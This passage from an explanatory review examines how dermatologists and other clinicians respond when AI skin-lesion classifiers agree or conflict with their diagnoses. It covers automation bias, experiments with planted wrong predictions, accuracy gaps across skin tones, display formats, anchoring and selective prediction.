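Dermatologists were more accurate when they were more confident, but they outperformed ADAE only at the highest confidence level, 5. They had no advantage at level 4, which most people would also call confident. Even at level 5, they missed 32 of 259 melanomas, while ADAE missed 15 but raised 50 false alarms to their 13. So the most confident dermatologists would have been right more often by ignoring ADAE, but they would have missed more melanomas. Those misses harmed no patients, because the dermatologists removed every lesion in the study.

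Answer speed, which the 2020 experiment used as a stand-in for confidence, is a rougher guide. In *Diagnostic accuracy and metacognition in dermatology*, Helm, Baroz and colleagues (2026) showed 50 clinical photographs to medical students, residents and board-certified dermatologists and gave them three diagnoses to choose from. The board-certified dermatologists were right 80% of the time when they answered fastest and 50% when they answered slowest, so even their fastest answers were wrong one time in five.

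The same dermatologists overestimated their accuracy by an average of 6.3 percentage points, and the students overestimated theirs by 14.8. Helm and colleagues also measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The dermatologists had a gamma correlation of 0.35, which means that when a right answer and a wrong answer differed in confidence, they were more confident in the right one about 68% of the time. The students were more confident in the right one 54% of the time, and chance would give 50%. The test included rashes as well as growths and provided neither dermoscopy nor a history, so dermatologists may judge their own accuracy better in a clinic.

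Experience can raise confidence without raising accuracy. In *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience*, Cartocci, Luschi and colleagues (2025) asked 157 dermatologists and residents to diagnose pigmented lesions on the face, where early melanoma looks very similar to harmless sun spots. Those with less than a year of dermoscopy experience were confident in 28% of their diagnoses, and those with more than eight years were confident in 64.5%. But the most experienced group correctly separated melanomas from other lesions 71.1% of the time, about the same as those with one to four years' experience (71.5%). Confident answers were right more often than unconfident ones (78.1% against 61.4%), by about the same amount at every level of experience. On these lesions, an expert's confidence was therefore no better a sign of a correct diagnosis than a beginner's.

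Better models weaken the rule further. When Yan and colleagues tested PanDerm with images from the same collection and the same seven diagnoses, the nine most competent clinicians gained 6 percentage points with its support. They did not separate confident answers from unconfident ones, so these experts may have gained only where they were unsure, as in 2020. Until someone makes that comparison with a current model, an expert has little reason to ignore the prediction entirely, and confidence is a better reason to keep a diagnosis after rechecking it than to skip the check.

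### Reconsidering one's own patients

Raters in an online game are not responsible for a patient's care, so Tschandl and colleagues also asked eight dermatologists and three residents in Vienna to reconsider cases they had managed in 2019. The physicians saw the photographs, the patient's age and sex, the body site and the CNN's probabilities, but the investigators did not tell them that the patients had been their own.

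With the CNN's support, the physicians switched from excision to monitoring in 7 of 45 decisions about benign lesions, without missing more cancers. Their average accuracy in naming the lesion rose from 55.6% to 75.0%. This suggests that a model's disagreement can spare some patients an operation, although the numbers are small. The study included only lesions that surgeons had removed, so the physicians had far more room to become less cautious than more cautious. No comparison group reviewed the cases again without the CNN, so some physicians might have changed their minds anyway, especially with no patient in the room and no responsibility for the outcome.

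In *Human and artificial intelligence make a great team*, Tschandl, Rinner and Kittler explain that regulations kept them from starting a prospective trial quickly enough, and they invite others to run one, but few have. *From algorithm performance to clinical value in AI-assisted skin cancer diagnostics* (Ocker-Serger, Livingstone and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 studies that looked beyond technical accuracy. Only one directly observed an effect on how doctors managed patients, and in that study, too, doctors with AI support removed fewer benign nevi.

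### How clinicians describe a conflicting output

Partridge, Gillespie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, interviewed 30 clinicians, mostly in Australia and New Zealand. Seven were melanographers, technicians who photograph patients' skin and pick out lesions for a doctor to examine. Most of the 30 had used AI tools for melanoma in a clinic or a study.

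Clinicians disagreed about how much authority an AI's opinion has. One GP said that using it was "just like having another person in the room", and that it had a kind of swarm intelligence. A dermatologist who had second-guessed a diagnosis after seeing the output called the AI "a less expert colleague, perhaps". Several experienced clinicians used AI as a tie-break for the few lesions they could not decide about. But one dermatologist said they would remove a lesion that still felt wrong after the AI called it benign, just as they would if a colleague had called it benign.

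More often, experienced clinicians looked at the output after making up their minds, hoping for confirmation. "I quite like it when AI agrees with me," one melanographer said. Partridge and colleagues question whether such clinicians are really collaborating with the AI. A clinician who consults a model for reassurance may be least inclined to reconsider when its prediction differs from theirs. The same may be true in mammography. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents who reread scans with AI changed their confidence in 19.2% of readings but their classification in only 9.7%.

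The clinicians treated AI as a junior colleague mainly because it assesses only an image, while they see the whole patient, who might have a hundred other moles. This is a good reason when the patient's history or other moles bear on the diagnosis, but a poor one when the disagreement is about a structure in the image and the model is better than the clinician at reading images.

The interviewers recruited people through their own professional contacts, in the countries with the world's highest rates of skin cancer, so less practised clinicians elsewhere may defer to the AI more. But a study of real examinations in Switzerland also found dermatologists reluctant to defer. In Goessinger, Niederfeilner and colleagues (2024), *Patient and dermatologists' perspectives on augmented intelligence for melanoma screening*, eight dermatologists reported high trust in the AI's results after more than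 90% of 205 examinations, but they trusted a benign classification over their own suspicion of cancer in only three examinations.

How often clinicians reject an AI's findings can change as they use it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced a tool that flags blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of its positive findings at first, but only 12% by the second year. Some still rejected about half, while others accepted nearly all. The rejection rate alone can't show whether they had learned when the tool was reliable or had stopped checking its findings.

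### A procedure for the clinician

Cardiologists surveyed for *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems* (2026) most often said they would order more tests if the AI contradicted them. Others would consult a colleague or recheck the patient's records. A dermatologist can also look for new information, often without leaving the room. Suppose the dermatologist examining the man with the brown patch has diagnosed a seborrhoeic keratosis, and the model then ranks melanoma first. The steps below follow from the evidence, though nobody has tested them as a set.

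1. Check the image and the tool. The dermatologist should retake a blurred photograph, and can take several from slightly different angles to see whether the prediction holds. Heinlein's team averaged ADAE's predictions over six photographs of each lesion for this reason. The tool must also suit the lesion. The 2020 CNN had learned from good images of pigmented lesions, and its accuracy fell from 76.2% to 53.9% on poor images and on types of lesion missing from its training set. ADAE wrongly flagged 11 of 18 benign lesions on palms and soles, and it missed most of the few melanomas without pigment. A pigmented patch on the back is well within the range of either.

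2. Name the feature in dispute. A seborrhoeic keratosis often has small white cysts and plugged, pore-like openings, while a melanoma may have an irregular network of pigment or a blue-white haze. If the dermatologist cannot point to anything that favours a keratosis, the diagnosis rests on a general impression. On the face, it can help to ask what is missing. Cartocci and colleagues describe earlier work in which readers learned to suspect melanoma when the typical features of harmless lesions were absent, and their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 78.5%.

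3. Look again, for something new. Staring at the same view for longer may not help, since Helm's dermatologists were least accurate when they took longest, although the hardest cases also take the most time. The dermatologist can feel the surface, ask again about changes, compare the patch with the man's other moles, and examine the skin around it. Sun damage in the surrounding skin, for example, is a clue to actinic keratosis that people often overlook.

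4. Decide, and record the reason. The dermatologist should keep the diagnosis if the second look turns up clear signs of a keratosis, or if the model lacked information that explains its answer. If the signs point to melanoma, or if they are unclear and the model is highly confident, the dermatologist should switch. Here the patch's recent growth, which a single photograph does not show, makes melanoma more likely, so unless the signs of a keratosis are unmistakable, the dermatologist should now treat the patch as a suspected melanoma.

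## Guarding against wrong predictions

Suppose instead that the dermatologist correctly suspected melanoma in the brown patch, but the model gave seborrhoeic keratosis a probability of 85% and melanoma 5%. The dermatologist may then abandon the correct diagnosis because of the model. When the CNN contradicted a correct diagnosis, the dermatologists in Maron's study gave it up 39% of the time.

### How clinicians lose a correct diagnosis

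A clinician can be misled while reasoning well. If the dermatologist thinks melanoma is three times as likely as a keratosis, and multiplies those odds by the model's, the result is:

Odds of melanoma = 3 × 5/85 = 0.18

The probability of melanoma is then about 15%, so changing the diagnosis would be reasonable, even though the new diagnosis would be wrong. Anyone who gives proper weight to a model that is usually right will occasionally make an error by following it. The error need not harm the patient, because a 15% chance of melanoma is still a good reason to remove the patch.

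Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough independent checking. A dermatologist who reads the AI's label "seborrhoeic keratosis" might look for the small white cysts that would confirm it, find something similar, and never examine the pigment network. A missing warning can have the same effect as a wrong label. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes an experiment with ten NHS breast-screening readers. Their median sensitivity for cancers that the AI failed to flag fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

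Most experiments record only whether clinicians switched their diagnosis. This doesn't show whether those who followed a wrong prediction checked too little or weighed the evidence properly and were unlucky. People also defer to human experts. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, the same incorrect advice misled physicians about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from an AI.

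### Experiments with planted errors

Tschandl and colleagues ran a second round of their online diagnosis game, with 155 raters, in which they falsified some of the CNN's output. Each test contained seven images with the CNN's real probabilities, two with falsified ones, and eight photographs that patients had taken. For the falsified predictions, the investigators chose images on which the CNN had ranked the correct diagnosis first, then swapped the probabilities so that a random wrong diagnosis ranked first instead.

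The real probabilities improved the raters' accuracy by a median of 9.5%, and the falsified ones reduced it by a median of 6.3%. The falsified probabilities reduced accuracy at every level of experience, although only 14 raters had used dermoscopy for more than ten years.

GPs have less dermatological knowledge to draw on. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, Micocci, Borsci and colleagues (2021) tested 50 GPs on ten lesions, each with a short patient history. The GPs chose a diagnosis and a plan, saw the output of a fictitious AI, and could then change their answers. The AI output was right for five everyday lesions and three harder ones. After the GPs saw it, correct diagnoses rose from 73.6% to 86.8% on the everyday lesions and from 37.5% to 54% on the harder ones.

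The investigators mislabelled the last two lesions, calling the benign one malignant and the malignant one benign. Correct diagnoses fell from 46% to 22%, and correct plans from 54% to 25%. The GPs were no less confident in these answers than before.

Only 10% of the GPs, or five people, correctly rejected the wrong advice, according to an index that the investigators calculated from each GP's right and wrong answers. The answers themselves are a little less alarming. The GPs made 100 diagnoses of these two lesions, of which 46 were right before they saw the wrong advice and 22 were right after. Unless some GPs switched from a wrong diagnosis to the right one, they kept nearly half of their correct diagnoses.

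The five GPs who resisted the wrong predictions were more likely to use a dermatoscope regularly. They are too few to establish much, but the link is plausible, because a GP who can see a lesion's structures has evidence to compare with the AI's label. Seventy per cent of the group had not used a dermatoscope in the past year.

According to Sánchez, Dratsch and colleagues found a larger effect in mammography. They first built up the trust of 27 radiologists with ten correct suggestions, then gave wrong ones for 12 of the next 40 mammograms. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

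### What planted errors can show about real ones

When investigators deliberately show clinicians wrong predictions, they can be confident that the advice, rather than the difficulty of the lesion, caused the loss of accuracy. It is harder to tell how large the loss would be in a clinic.

Tschandl and colleagues falsified only correct predictions. Lesions that a CNN gets right tend to be easier for people too, so the raters had more correct diagnoses that a false prediction could lead them to change. Cino and colleagues found that real errors cluster on lesions that experts also find difficult. The falsified probabilities also looked as confident as the originals, whereas Maron's CNN tended to be less confident when it was wrong. Both differences exaggerate the danger of wrong predictions. But a diagnosis picked at random may be absurd, such as a vascular lesion for a flat brown mole, and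 a model's real mistakes are usually more believable.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, used a real model's mistakes. They asked 623 members of the public to tell melanomas from nevi in 12 photographs each, and chose the photographs so that the model was right on ten and wrong on two. Among participants who saw only the prediction and its confidence, accuracy rose by 8.6 percentage points when the model was right and fell by 14.6 points when it was wrong. They still gained overall, because right predictions outnumbered wrong ones by five to one:

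(10/12 × 8.6) − (2/12 × 14.6) = 4.7 points

If people reacted the same way to a worse model, it would do them more harm than good only if it was wrong on more than 37% of the photographs. Written explanations from a language model increased both the gain from correct predictions and the loss from wrong ones.

In the same project, 153 primary care physicians named skin diseases, mostly rashes, from a photograph. Their leading diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without AI and about 33% with it, and wrong predictions hardly affected them. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe), Xu explains that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it. This may partly explain why wrong predictions had so little effect, since medical students given the same task followed the AI more. But the physicians also had few correct diagnoses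 to abandon, because they were rarely right without AI.

Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, also found physicians hard to mislead. They recruited 389 board-certified dermatologists and 459 primary care physicians, as well as dermatology residents and other doctors, from 39 countries. The physicians saw photographs of 46 skin diseases and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each. They then saw an AI's suggestion, which they could ignore, add to their list or put first.

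When the suggestion was wrong, the dermatologists and primary care physicians replaced a correct leading diagnosis with it in fewer than 2% of cases. But in most cases with a wrong suggestion, they had no correct leading diagnosis to replace. On the main diseases in the test, dermatologists' leading diagnoses were right 27% of the time and primary care physicians' 13%. If they were right as often on the images that the AI got wrong, dermatologists gave up at most about 7% of their correct diagnoses and primary care physicians at most about 15%. Both figures are still far below the 39% in Maron's study. It may have helped that the physicians could add the AI's suggestion to a list, which let them take it seriously without dropping their own diagnosis.

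The table compares how much accuracy clinicians lost with AI support on images that the AI got wrong. The figure for Maron's dermatologists comes from the four cells. Of every 18 images that the CNN got wrong, they diagnosed 10 correctly on their own and about 6 with the CNN.

| Participants | How they answered | Wrong predictions | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPs (Micocci and colleagues) | Seven options | Planted | −24 points |
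| Dermatologists (Maron and colleagues) | Two options | Real | About −22 points |
| Public, prediction only (Xu and colleagues) | Two options | Real | −14.6 points |
| Mostly dermatologists and trainees (Tschandl and colleagues) | Seven options | Planted | −6.3% (median) |
| Dermatologists (Groh and colleagues) | Free text | Mostly real | −1.2 points |
| Primary care physicians (Groh and colleagues) | Free text | Mostly real | −1.2 points |

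The harm from wrong predictions seems to depend more on how often people would have been right alone than on whether the errors were planted or real. A dermatologist choosing between melanoma and nevus is usually right, so a wrong prediction can lower their accuracy more than that of someone trying to name a rash from a single photograph.

### Where models go wrong

Most classifiers have to choose from a fixed list of diagnoses. The CNN in the 2020 experiment had seven. It gave each one a score, and then a formula called softmax turned the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%:

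Probability of a diagnosis = e^(its score) ÷ the sum of e^(score) over all seven

The softmax formula converts a model's scores for the possible diagnoses into probabilities, and only the differences between the scores affect the result. In an invented example, an ordinary mole scores 6 for nevus and 2 for each of the other six diagnoses. A rare tumour unlike anything in the training images scores −4 for nevus and −8 for each of the others. The formula gives both lesions a 90% probability of being a nevus. A model limited to these seven diagnoses can't give the right answer for a Merkel cell tumour, which isn't one of them, and it may give a wrong answer with high confidence.

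Poor images are a more common problem. The self-taken photographs on which the 2020 CNN did badly came from 93 people at high risk of skin cancer, who sent in 1,521 pictures of 596 lesions. Tschandl and colleagues found that the CNN flagged only 58.7% of the individual pictures of cancers and precancers. When they combined the pictures of each lesion, it caught 81.1% of these lesions, but specificity fell from 93.3% to 88.3%. Taking more pictures therefore catches more cancers but also causes some extra false alarms. The set contained only 37 malignant or precancerous lesions, and no melanomas.

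*Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a meta-analysis of 18 studies, found that AI performed substantially worse in community and smartphone settings. Tests of ADAE and PanDerm also showed weaknesses on melanomas without pigment and those on the palms and soles. In the cases Xu and colleagues examined, the AI tended to do better than people when the signs of disease were subtle, and worse when the disease looked atypical or the image contained something unexpected. So a clinician has reason to trust the prediction less when something in the image looks odd.

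Some predictions look wrong because of how the developer set the threshold. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* followed 1,230 lesions that specialist clinics saw after an AI assessment. The AI was highly sensitive to cancer, but the diagnosis it presented matched the histopathology in only 28.6% of cases. The investigators suspect that the images were poorer than those used in training. They also explain that a system may label a lesion "melanoma" when it calculates only a 5% chance of melanoma, to avoid missing cases. A dermatologist who reads that label as "cannot be ruled out" will be less likely to dismiss the tool as unreliable.

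Clinicians see predictions one patient at a time, so they can't discover every weakness from their own cases. Hundreds of US hospitals used a sepsis warning model before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes, as Sánchez recounts. A skin cancer service can look for such weaknesses by comparing predictions with histopathology across all its patients, including by body site and skin tone. It should repeat the comparison whenever the developer changes the model. Nahm, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology*, warn that updates to commercial language models can disrupt a workflow that a clinic has already validated.

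### Darker skin

*Artificial intelligence vs. dermoscopy for malignancy risk stratification of pigmented skin lesions* notes that most models rely on two public archives, HAM10000 and ISIC, that contain too few images of cancer in darker skin. Researchers usually group patients by the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I, very pale skin that always burns, to type VI, the most deeply pigmented. The meta-analysis of 18 studies found that AI tended to be more accurate for types I to III than for types IV to VI.

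Housley, Samia and Motaparthi (2025) tested ChatGPT-4o on 324 biopsy-confirmed images in *Performance Evaluation of ChatGPT-4o in Dermatological Diagnoses Across Fitzpatrick Skin Types*. The model was less sensitive and less specific for melanoma in skin types III to VI than in types I and II. OpenAI released it in 2024, and later models may do better or worse.

Groh and colleagues tested how physicians diagnose skin disease with suggestions from an AI that had similar accuracy across skin tones but was right only 47% of the time. Some physicians instead received suggestions from an artificially improved version that was right 84% of the time. Most of the photographs showed one of eight diseases. Seven of these are not cancers, and the eighth is cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, a cancer of immune cells that can look like eczema.

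Even the weaker AI raised the accuracy of dermatologists' leading diagnoses from 27% to 36%, and of primary care physicians' from 13% to 22%. The better version added about eight points more, and primary care physicians who used it were four points more accurate than dermatologists without AI.

Without AI, physicians were about four percentage points less accurate on dark skin (types V and VI) than on lighter skin. With the weaker AI, this gap widened by five points among primary care physicians but did not clearly change among dermatologists. The AI was no less accurate on dark skin, so the extra gap must have come from how the physicians used its suggestions. Groh and colleagues suggest that generalists know less about which diseases they can rule out on dark skin, so they are less able to judge an alternative the AI offers. Primary care physicians who saw mostly white patients had a larger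 gap than average even before seeing the AI's suggestions.

Dermatologists were also less likely to plan a biopsy referral for the lymphoma when it was on dark skin, but more likely to plan one for two common, harmless rashes on dark skin.

In the later experiments by Xu and colleagues, the gap shrank from 3.3 points to 1.7 among members of the public separating melanomas from nevi, and from 4.6 to 2.9 among primary care physicians, though changes this small could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues attribute the contrast to the accuracy of their AI, which was right about 80% of the time. They point out that the gap also narrowed among the primary care physicians who had the better version of Groh's AI. If they are right, a service that wants to protect patients with darker skin needs a model that is accurate enough as well as equally accurate across skin tones.

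Apart from the lymphoma, none of these experiments tested clinicians with AI on skin cancer in darker skin. Dermatologists may also be less able to catch the AI's errors in darker skin. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* reports that published dermoscopy studies of darker skin are generally small and rarely give sensitivity and specificity for each skin type. The model and the clinician checking it may therefore both be least accurate for patients with darker skin.

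### Which remedies have evidence

Diagnostic skill seems to offer some protection. GPs who used a dermatoscope resisted wrong advice better than other GPs, and physicians followed the AI less than medical students did. None of these studies tested whether training clinicians in dermoscopy makes them harder to mislead. Any protection might fade if long use of AI weakens a clinician's skills.

The evidence on training people about AI comes from outside dermatology. Sánchez describes a trial of 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Half then received a language model's normal advice on six written cases, and the other half received advice with serious errors deliberately added to three of the six. The physicians who saw the errors reasoned less accurately, so the course did not fully protect them. It may still have helped, but the trial included no untrained physicians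 for comparison.

Feedback has slightly more support in dermatology. The dermatologists in Maron's study corrected more of their mistakes after seeing their results halfway through, although chance could explain the overall improvement. Groh and colleagues showed physicians the correct diagnosis after every image, which may be one reason so few were misled. But every participant received this feedback, so the study can't isolate its effect. Such feedback would also be hard to give in a clinic, where histopathology takes days and benign-looking lesions never reach a pathologist.

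A general warning that the AI makes mistakes is easy to add, and could do more harm than good. Suppose that such a warning had halved how often Maron's dermatologists switched, whether the CNN was right or wrong. Their accuracy would have been:

55% + (27% × 0.23) + (10% × 0.805) = 69.3%

Without a warning it was about 73.5%. In every 100 images, the warning would have stopped clinicians from abandoning about two correct diagnoses, but also from correcting about six wrong ones. It would help overall only where the clinician was more accurate than the model, or if it made clinicians better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. A specific warning, such as "few images of palms and soles in the training data", is more likely to help them do that. Physicians in Groh's experiment read only that the model was "not perfectly accurate", and again every group saw the warning.

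A tool can also withhold its prediction when an image is unsuitable. The case for this is stronger, but it rests on tests of models alone, not of clinicians using them. Withholding predictions on poor and unfamiliar images would have removed many of the 2020 CNN's errors. Withholding them when the model's confidence is low would prevent some of these errors, but the softmax example shows why it would not prevent them all. A tool needs separate checks for blur and for lesions unlike its training images. The second check is difficult, and a model that misclassifies a rare tumour may also fail to detect that it is unfamiliar.

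A skin tool that declines to assess an image should say so and give the reason, for example that the image is blurred. The breast-screening readers missed more cancers when the AI left them unmarked, presumably because they took the missing mark as reassurance. A blank result from a skin tool could mislead a clinician in the same way.

Clinicians can also make sure they have their own reason for following or overriding a prediction. Sánchez cites a 2026 opinion article by Sokol, which reports that the body handling negligence claims against the NHS in England has received its first claims in which the use of AI may have played a part. Sokol advises clinicians to be able to justify accepting or rejecting a recommendation with reasons other than the system's output. If the dermatologist discharges the man with the brown patch, the notes should therefore describe the cysts and pore-like openings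 the dermatologist saw, and not just record "AI: seborrhoeic keratosis, 85%".

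## Choosing how and when the prediction is shown

A screen could have presented that 85% prediction in several ways. It could have named only seborrhoeic keratosis, listed melanoma below it at 5%, or given a single figure for the risk of cancer. It could also have hidden the prediction until the dermatologist had entered a diagnosis. The dermatologist might have responded differently depending on the display, even though the model's output was the same.

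### Four displays compared

Tschandl and colleagues used their online diagnosis game to test how much the form of the output matters. Raters first diagnosed an image alone, then saw one of four kinds of support. Three came from the same CNN: its probabilities for all seven diagnoses, its probability that the lesion was malignant, and similar images from a database with their known diagnoses. The fourth showed how often 511 people who rated the images in an earlier study had chosen each of the seven diagnoses.

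| What the raters saw | Average time to answer | Did diagnosis improve? |
|---|---|---|
| AI probabilities for all seven diagnoses | 4.6 seconds | Yes |
| AI probability of malignancy | 5.2 seconds | No |
| Similar images with known diagnoses | 16.5 seconds | No |
| Ratings by other people | 4.5 seconds | Yes |
| No support | 5.6 seconds | – |

Both displays that helped gave a figure for every diagnosis the raters could choose. The malignancy probability gave only the overall chance of malignancy, so it hid many disagreements. The seven diagnoses form 21 pairs, and in nine of them both diagnoses are classed as malignant or both as benign. If a rater diagnosed basal cell carcinoma and the CNN's first choice was melanoma, a display of "84% malignant" would have looked like agreement.

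The malignancy probability was also unlikely to help in this task, because raters had to name the lesion. Tschandl and colleagues suggest that the probability may suit a simpler decision, such as whether to biopsy, but they did not test this.

Similar images took the most effort. Raters had to compare the lesion with a set of thumbnails and work out the diagnosis for themselves, and they enlarged fewer thumbnails as they went on. The images took about 12 seconds longer per lesion than the list of probabilities, which would add eight minutes in a clinic that assessed 40 lesions. Other ways of choosing and arranging the images might work better.

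As one alternative, Xu and colleagues showed only images whose diagnosis matched the model's prediction. Among members of the public, accuracy rose by 10.9 percentage points when the prediction was right and fell by 17.0 points when it was wrong. Both changes were slightly larger than with the prediction alone. Seeing several images of melanoma makes a melanoma prediction more persuasive, whether or not it is correct. If the tool instead retrieves the closest matches regardless of diagnosis, the clinician can see that some similar lesions were benign.

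Other people's ratings improved diagnosis, but a clinic could not collect 511 opinions on a new lesion during a patient's visit. The improvement still suggests that the form of the support mattered. The ratings and the CNN's probabilities came from very different sources, and both helped when they were shown across all seven diagnoses. The same CNN did not help in its other two forms.

### What a ranked list allows

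Suppose again that the dermatologist thinks melanoma is three times as likely as a keratosis, and the screen shows only "seborrhoeic keratosis". The dermatologist can accept the label or override it. But the same label could stand for very different probabilities. With keratosis at 85% and melanoma at 5%, as before, the chance of melanoma is about 15%. If the model had instead given keratosis 45% and melanoma 40%, the result would be:

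Odds of melanoma = 3 × 40/45 = 2.7

That is a probability of 73%, so the dermatologist should keep the diagnosis of melanoma even though the model's first choice is a keratosis. The dermatologist reinterprets the output as evidence that melanoma is a serious possibility, which the label alone would not have shown.

The raters in the 2020 experiment may have reasoned similarly, since the diagnoses they kept were usually ranked second or third by the CNN. But a ranked list can also give false reassurance, because a list of seven always includes the clinician's own diagnosis, and melanoma could rank second with a probability of only 5%. The list should therefore show the probabilities as well as the order.

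Göndöcs and Dörfler (2023), in *AI in Medical Diagnosis*, interviewed 17 dermatologists about diagnosing melanoma with AI, although none had used it in a clinic. They concluded that AI separates predicting what a lesion is from judging what to make of that prediction, two steps that a doctor working alone does together. A list of probabilities leaves more of the judgement to the doctor. One dermatologist might see a 5% chance of melanoma as reassuring, while another might remove the lesion because of it.

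### Before or after the clinician's own diagnosis

People's judgments tend to stay close to the first information they receive, which psychologists call anchoring. The anchor can be the AI prediction if it is on the screen from the start, or the clinician's own diagnosis if they record it before seeing the prediction.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured how strongly an AI's answer pulls on experts. They asked 28 people who work in pathology, nearly all of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, the same people estimated the percentages again with an AI's estimate on the screen. A statistical model of their answers gave almost equal weight to the two sources:

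Final estimate = constant + 0.55 × own earlier estimate + 0.44 × AI's estimate

For half the images, the experts had only ten seconds each. They gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.48 under this time pressure and 0.41 without it, so anchoring may be worse in a busy clinic.

The AI generally brought the experts' estimates of the percentage of tumour cells closer to the truth. But some genetic tests need a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, and the AI caused slightly more errors than it corrected in judging whether samples met that threshold. In 38 of 560 assessments (7%), an expert who had been on the correct side of 25% moved to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. In 29, the AI's advice corrected a mistake. An expert who correctly puts a sample at 28% and then sees an AI estimate of 16% might settle on 23%, a small change that reverses the decision. A dermatologist's estimate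 of the chance of melanoma could similarly drop just below the level at which they would remove a lesion.

Weighting advice and one's own estimate about equally can be rational if the advice is good and independent of that estimate, as Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge. No group repeated the task without AI, so some of the 38 changes may have been ordinary inconsistency. The study also can't show whether entering a new estimate before seeing the AI's would have reduced the AI's influence, because the AI's estimate was always visible in the second round.

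Most skin cancer studies can't answer that question either, because they test only one order. In nine of the 12 studies in the meta-analysis *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*, the same readers diagnosed each case first without AI and then with it.

Xu and colleagues compared the two orders by randomly assigning members of the public and primary care physicians to see the AI's prediction either straight away or after making a diagnosis. Those who saw it straight away made a diagnosis and then reconsidered it with the prediction hidden, so everyone made two decisions. Final accuracy differed between the two orders by half a percentage point among the public and two points among the physicians, and both differences could be due to chance. The physicians' result is too imprecise to rule out a difference of several points.

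Xu and colleagues nevertheless recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis first, because showing the AI's prediction first seemed to make people more deferential. They counted participants as deferential if they were right only on images the AI also got right. Among the public, the share of deferential participants was 8.4 percentage points higher on average when the AI's prediction came first, although this could be due to chance. Among physicians who also saw explanations from a language model, it was 19 points higher. However, the measure is crude because each member of the public saw only two wrong predictions, so anyone who would have misjudged both images without help still counted as deferential.

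Stronger support for having clinicians record a diagnosis before they see the prediction comes from outside dermatology. In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, physicians diagnosed cases while thinking aloud. They were most accurate when they received the AI's advice after their initial diagnosis, less accurate when they received it with the clinical information, and least accurate when they received no advice. Those who received the advice after their initial diagnosis examined the clinical information more thoroughly and were better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice.

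The dermatologists in Maron's study lacked that ability, with a d′ of only 0.18. They too had diagnosed every image before seeing the CNN's answer, so recording a first diagnosis does not guarantee good judgement about advice. Recording one may help more when the clinician also has to give reasons, as physicians do when they think aloud.

Late advice can also provoke resistance. *The Devil's Advocate*, which describes an experiment with 30 experienced specialists in rehabilitation medicine, argues that late advice makes a disagreement with the AI more obvious. Senior experts in particular may then feel that the AI is challenging their authority. If so, a senior dermatologist who has just entered "nevus" may be less open to the AI's prediction than one who has not yet committed to an answer.

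Asking for a plan first at least seems workable in a clinic. *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools* (Allen, Yawson and colleagues, 2024) describes a prospective study in which dermatologists estimated the chance of malignancy and chose a plan before they saw the AI's result, and could then revise both. Their sensitivity and specificity improved, and unnecessary removals of benign nevi fell by 19.2%. No group saw the AI's result first, so the study does not show that this order is better.

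Recording a clinician's first diagnosis also lets a service see how the AI's prediction changed it. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), X-ray readers selected the features they could see, made a diagnosis and rated their confidence before the AI's result appeared, then entered a final diagnosis and confidence rating. By comparing both diagnoses with the histopathology results, a skin cancer service could work out how often its clinicians corrected a mistake and how often they abandoned a correct diagnosis. If it stores only the final diagnosis, it can't tell clinicians who already agreed with the AI from those who switched to its answer.

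If the tool has the clinician's diagnosis, it can also adjust how much it shows. Xu and colleagues suggest a brief rationale in routine cases and more evidence, such as similar cases or conflicting features, when the clinician's diagnosis differs from the tool's.

Groh and colleagues gave physicians a confidence slider preset to 50%, and most left it there. A form with a blank confidence field that the clinician has to fill in would give a more useful record.

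### Withholding the prediction

A tool can also hide predictions that are likely to be wrong, an approach called selective prediction. Usually, the tool shows a prediction only if the model's confidence is above a set level. Developers often estimate the benefit by simulation, assuming that clinicians who see no prediction will decide exactly as they would without AI.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption with 259 clinicians who treat hospital patients. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease can cause this condition, alone or together, and each needs its own treatment. The clinicians saw three cases without AI, then six with it, three of which included at least one potentially harmful prediction.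 One group saw all the predictions, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the potentially harmful ones.

The table shows how the clinicians did on the conditions for which the AI's prediction was potentially harmful.

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
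| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions prevented almost all the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed treatments. Clinicians seem to have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had ticked a box to confirm that the prediction could still be positive. The other predictions on the screen may have added to the problem by drawing attention to the causes shown there.

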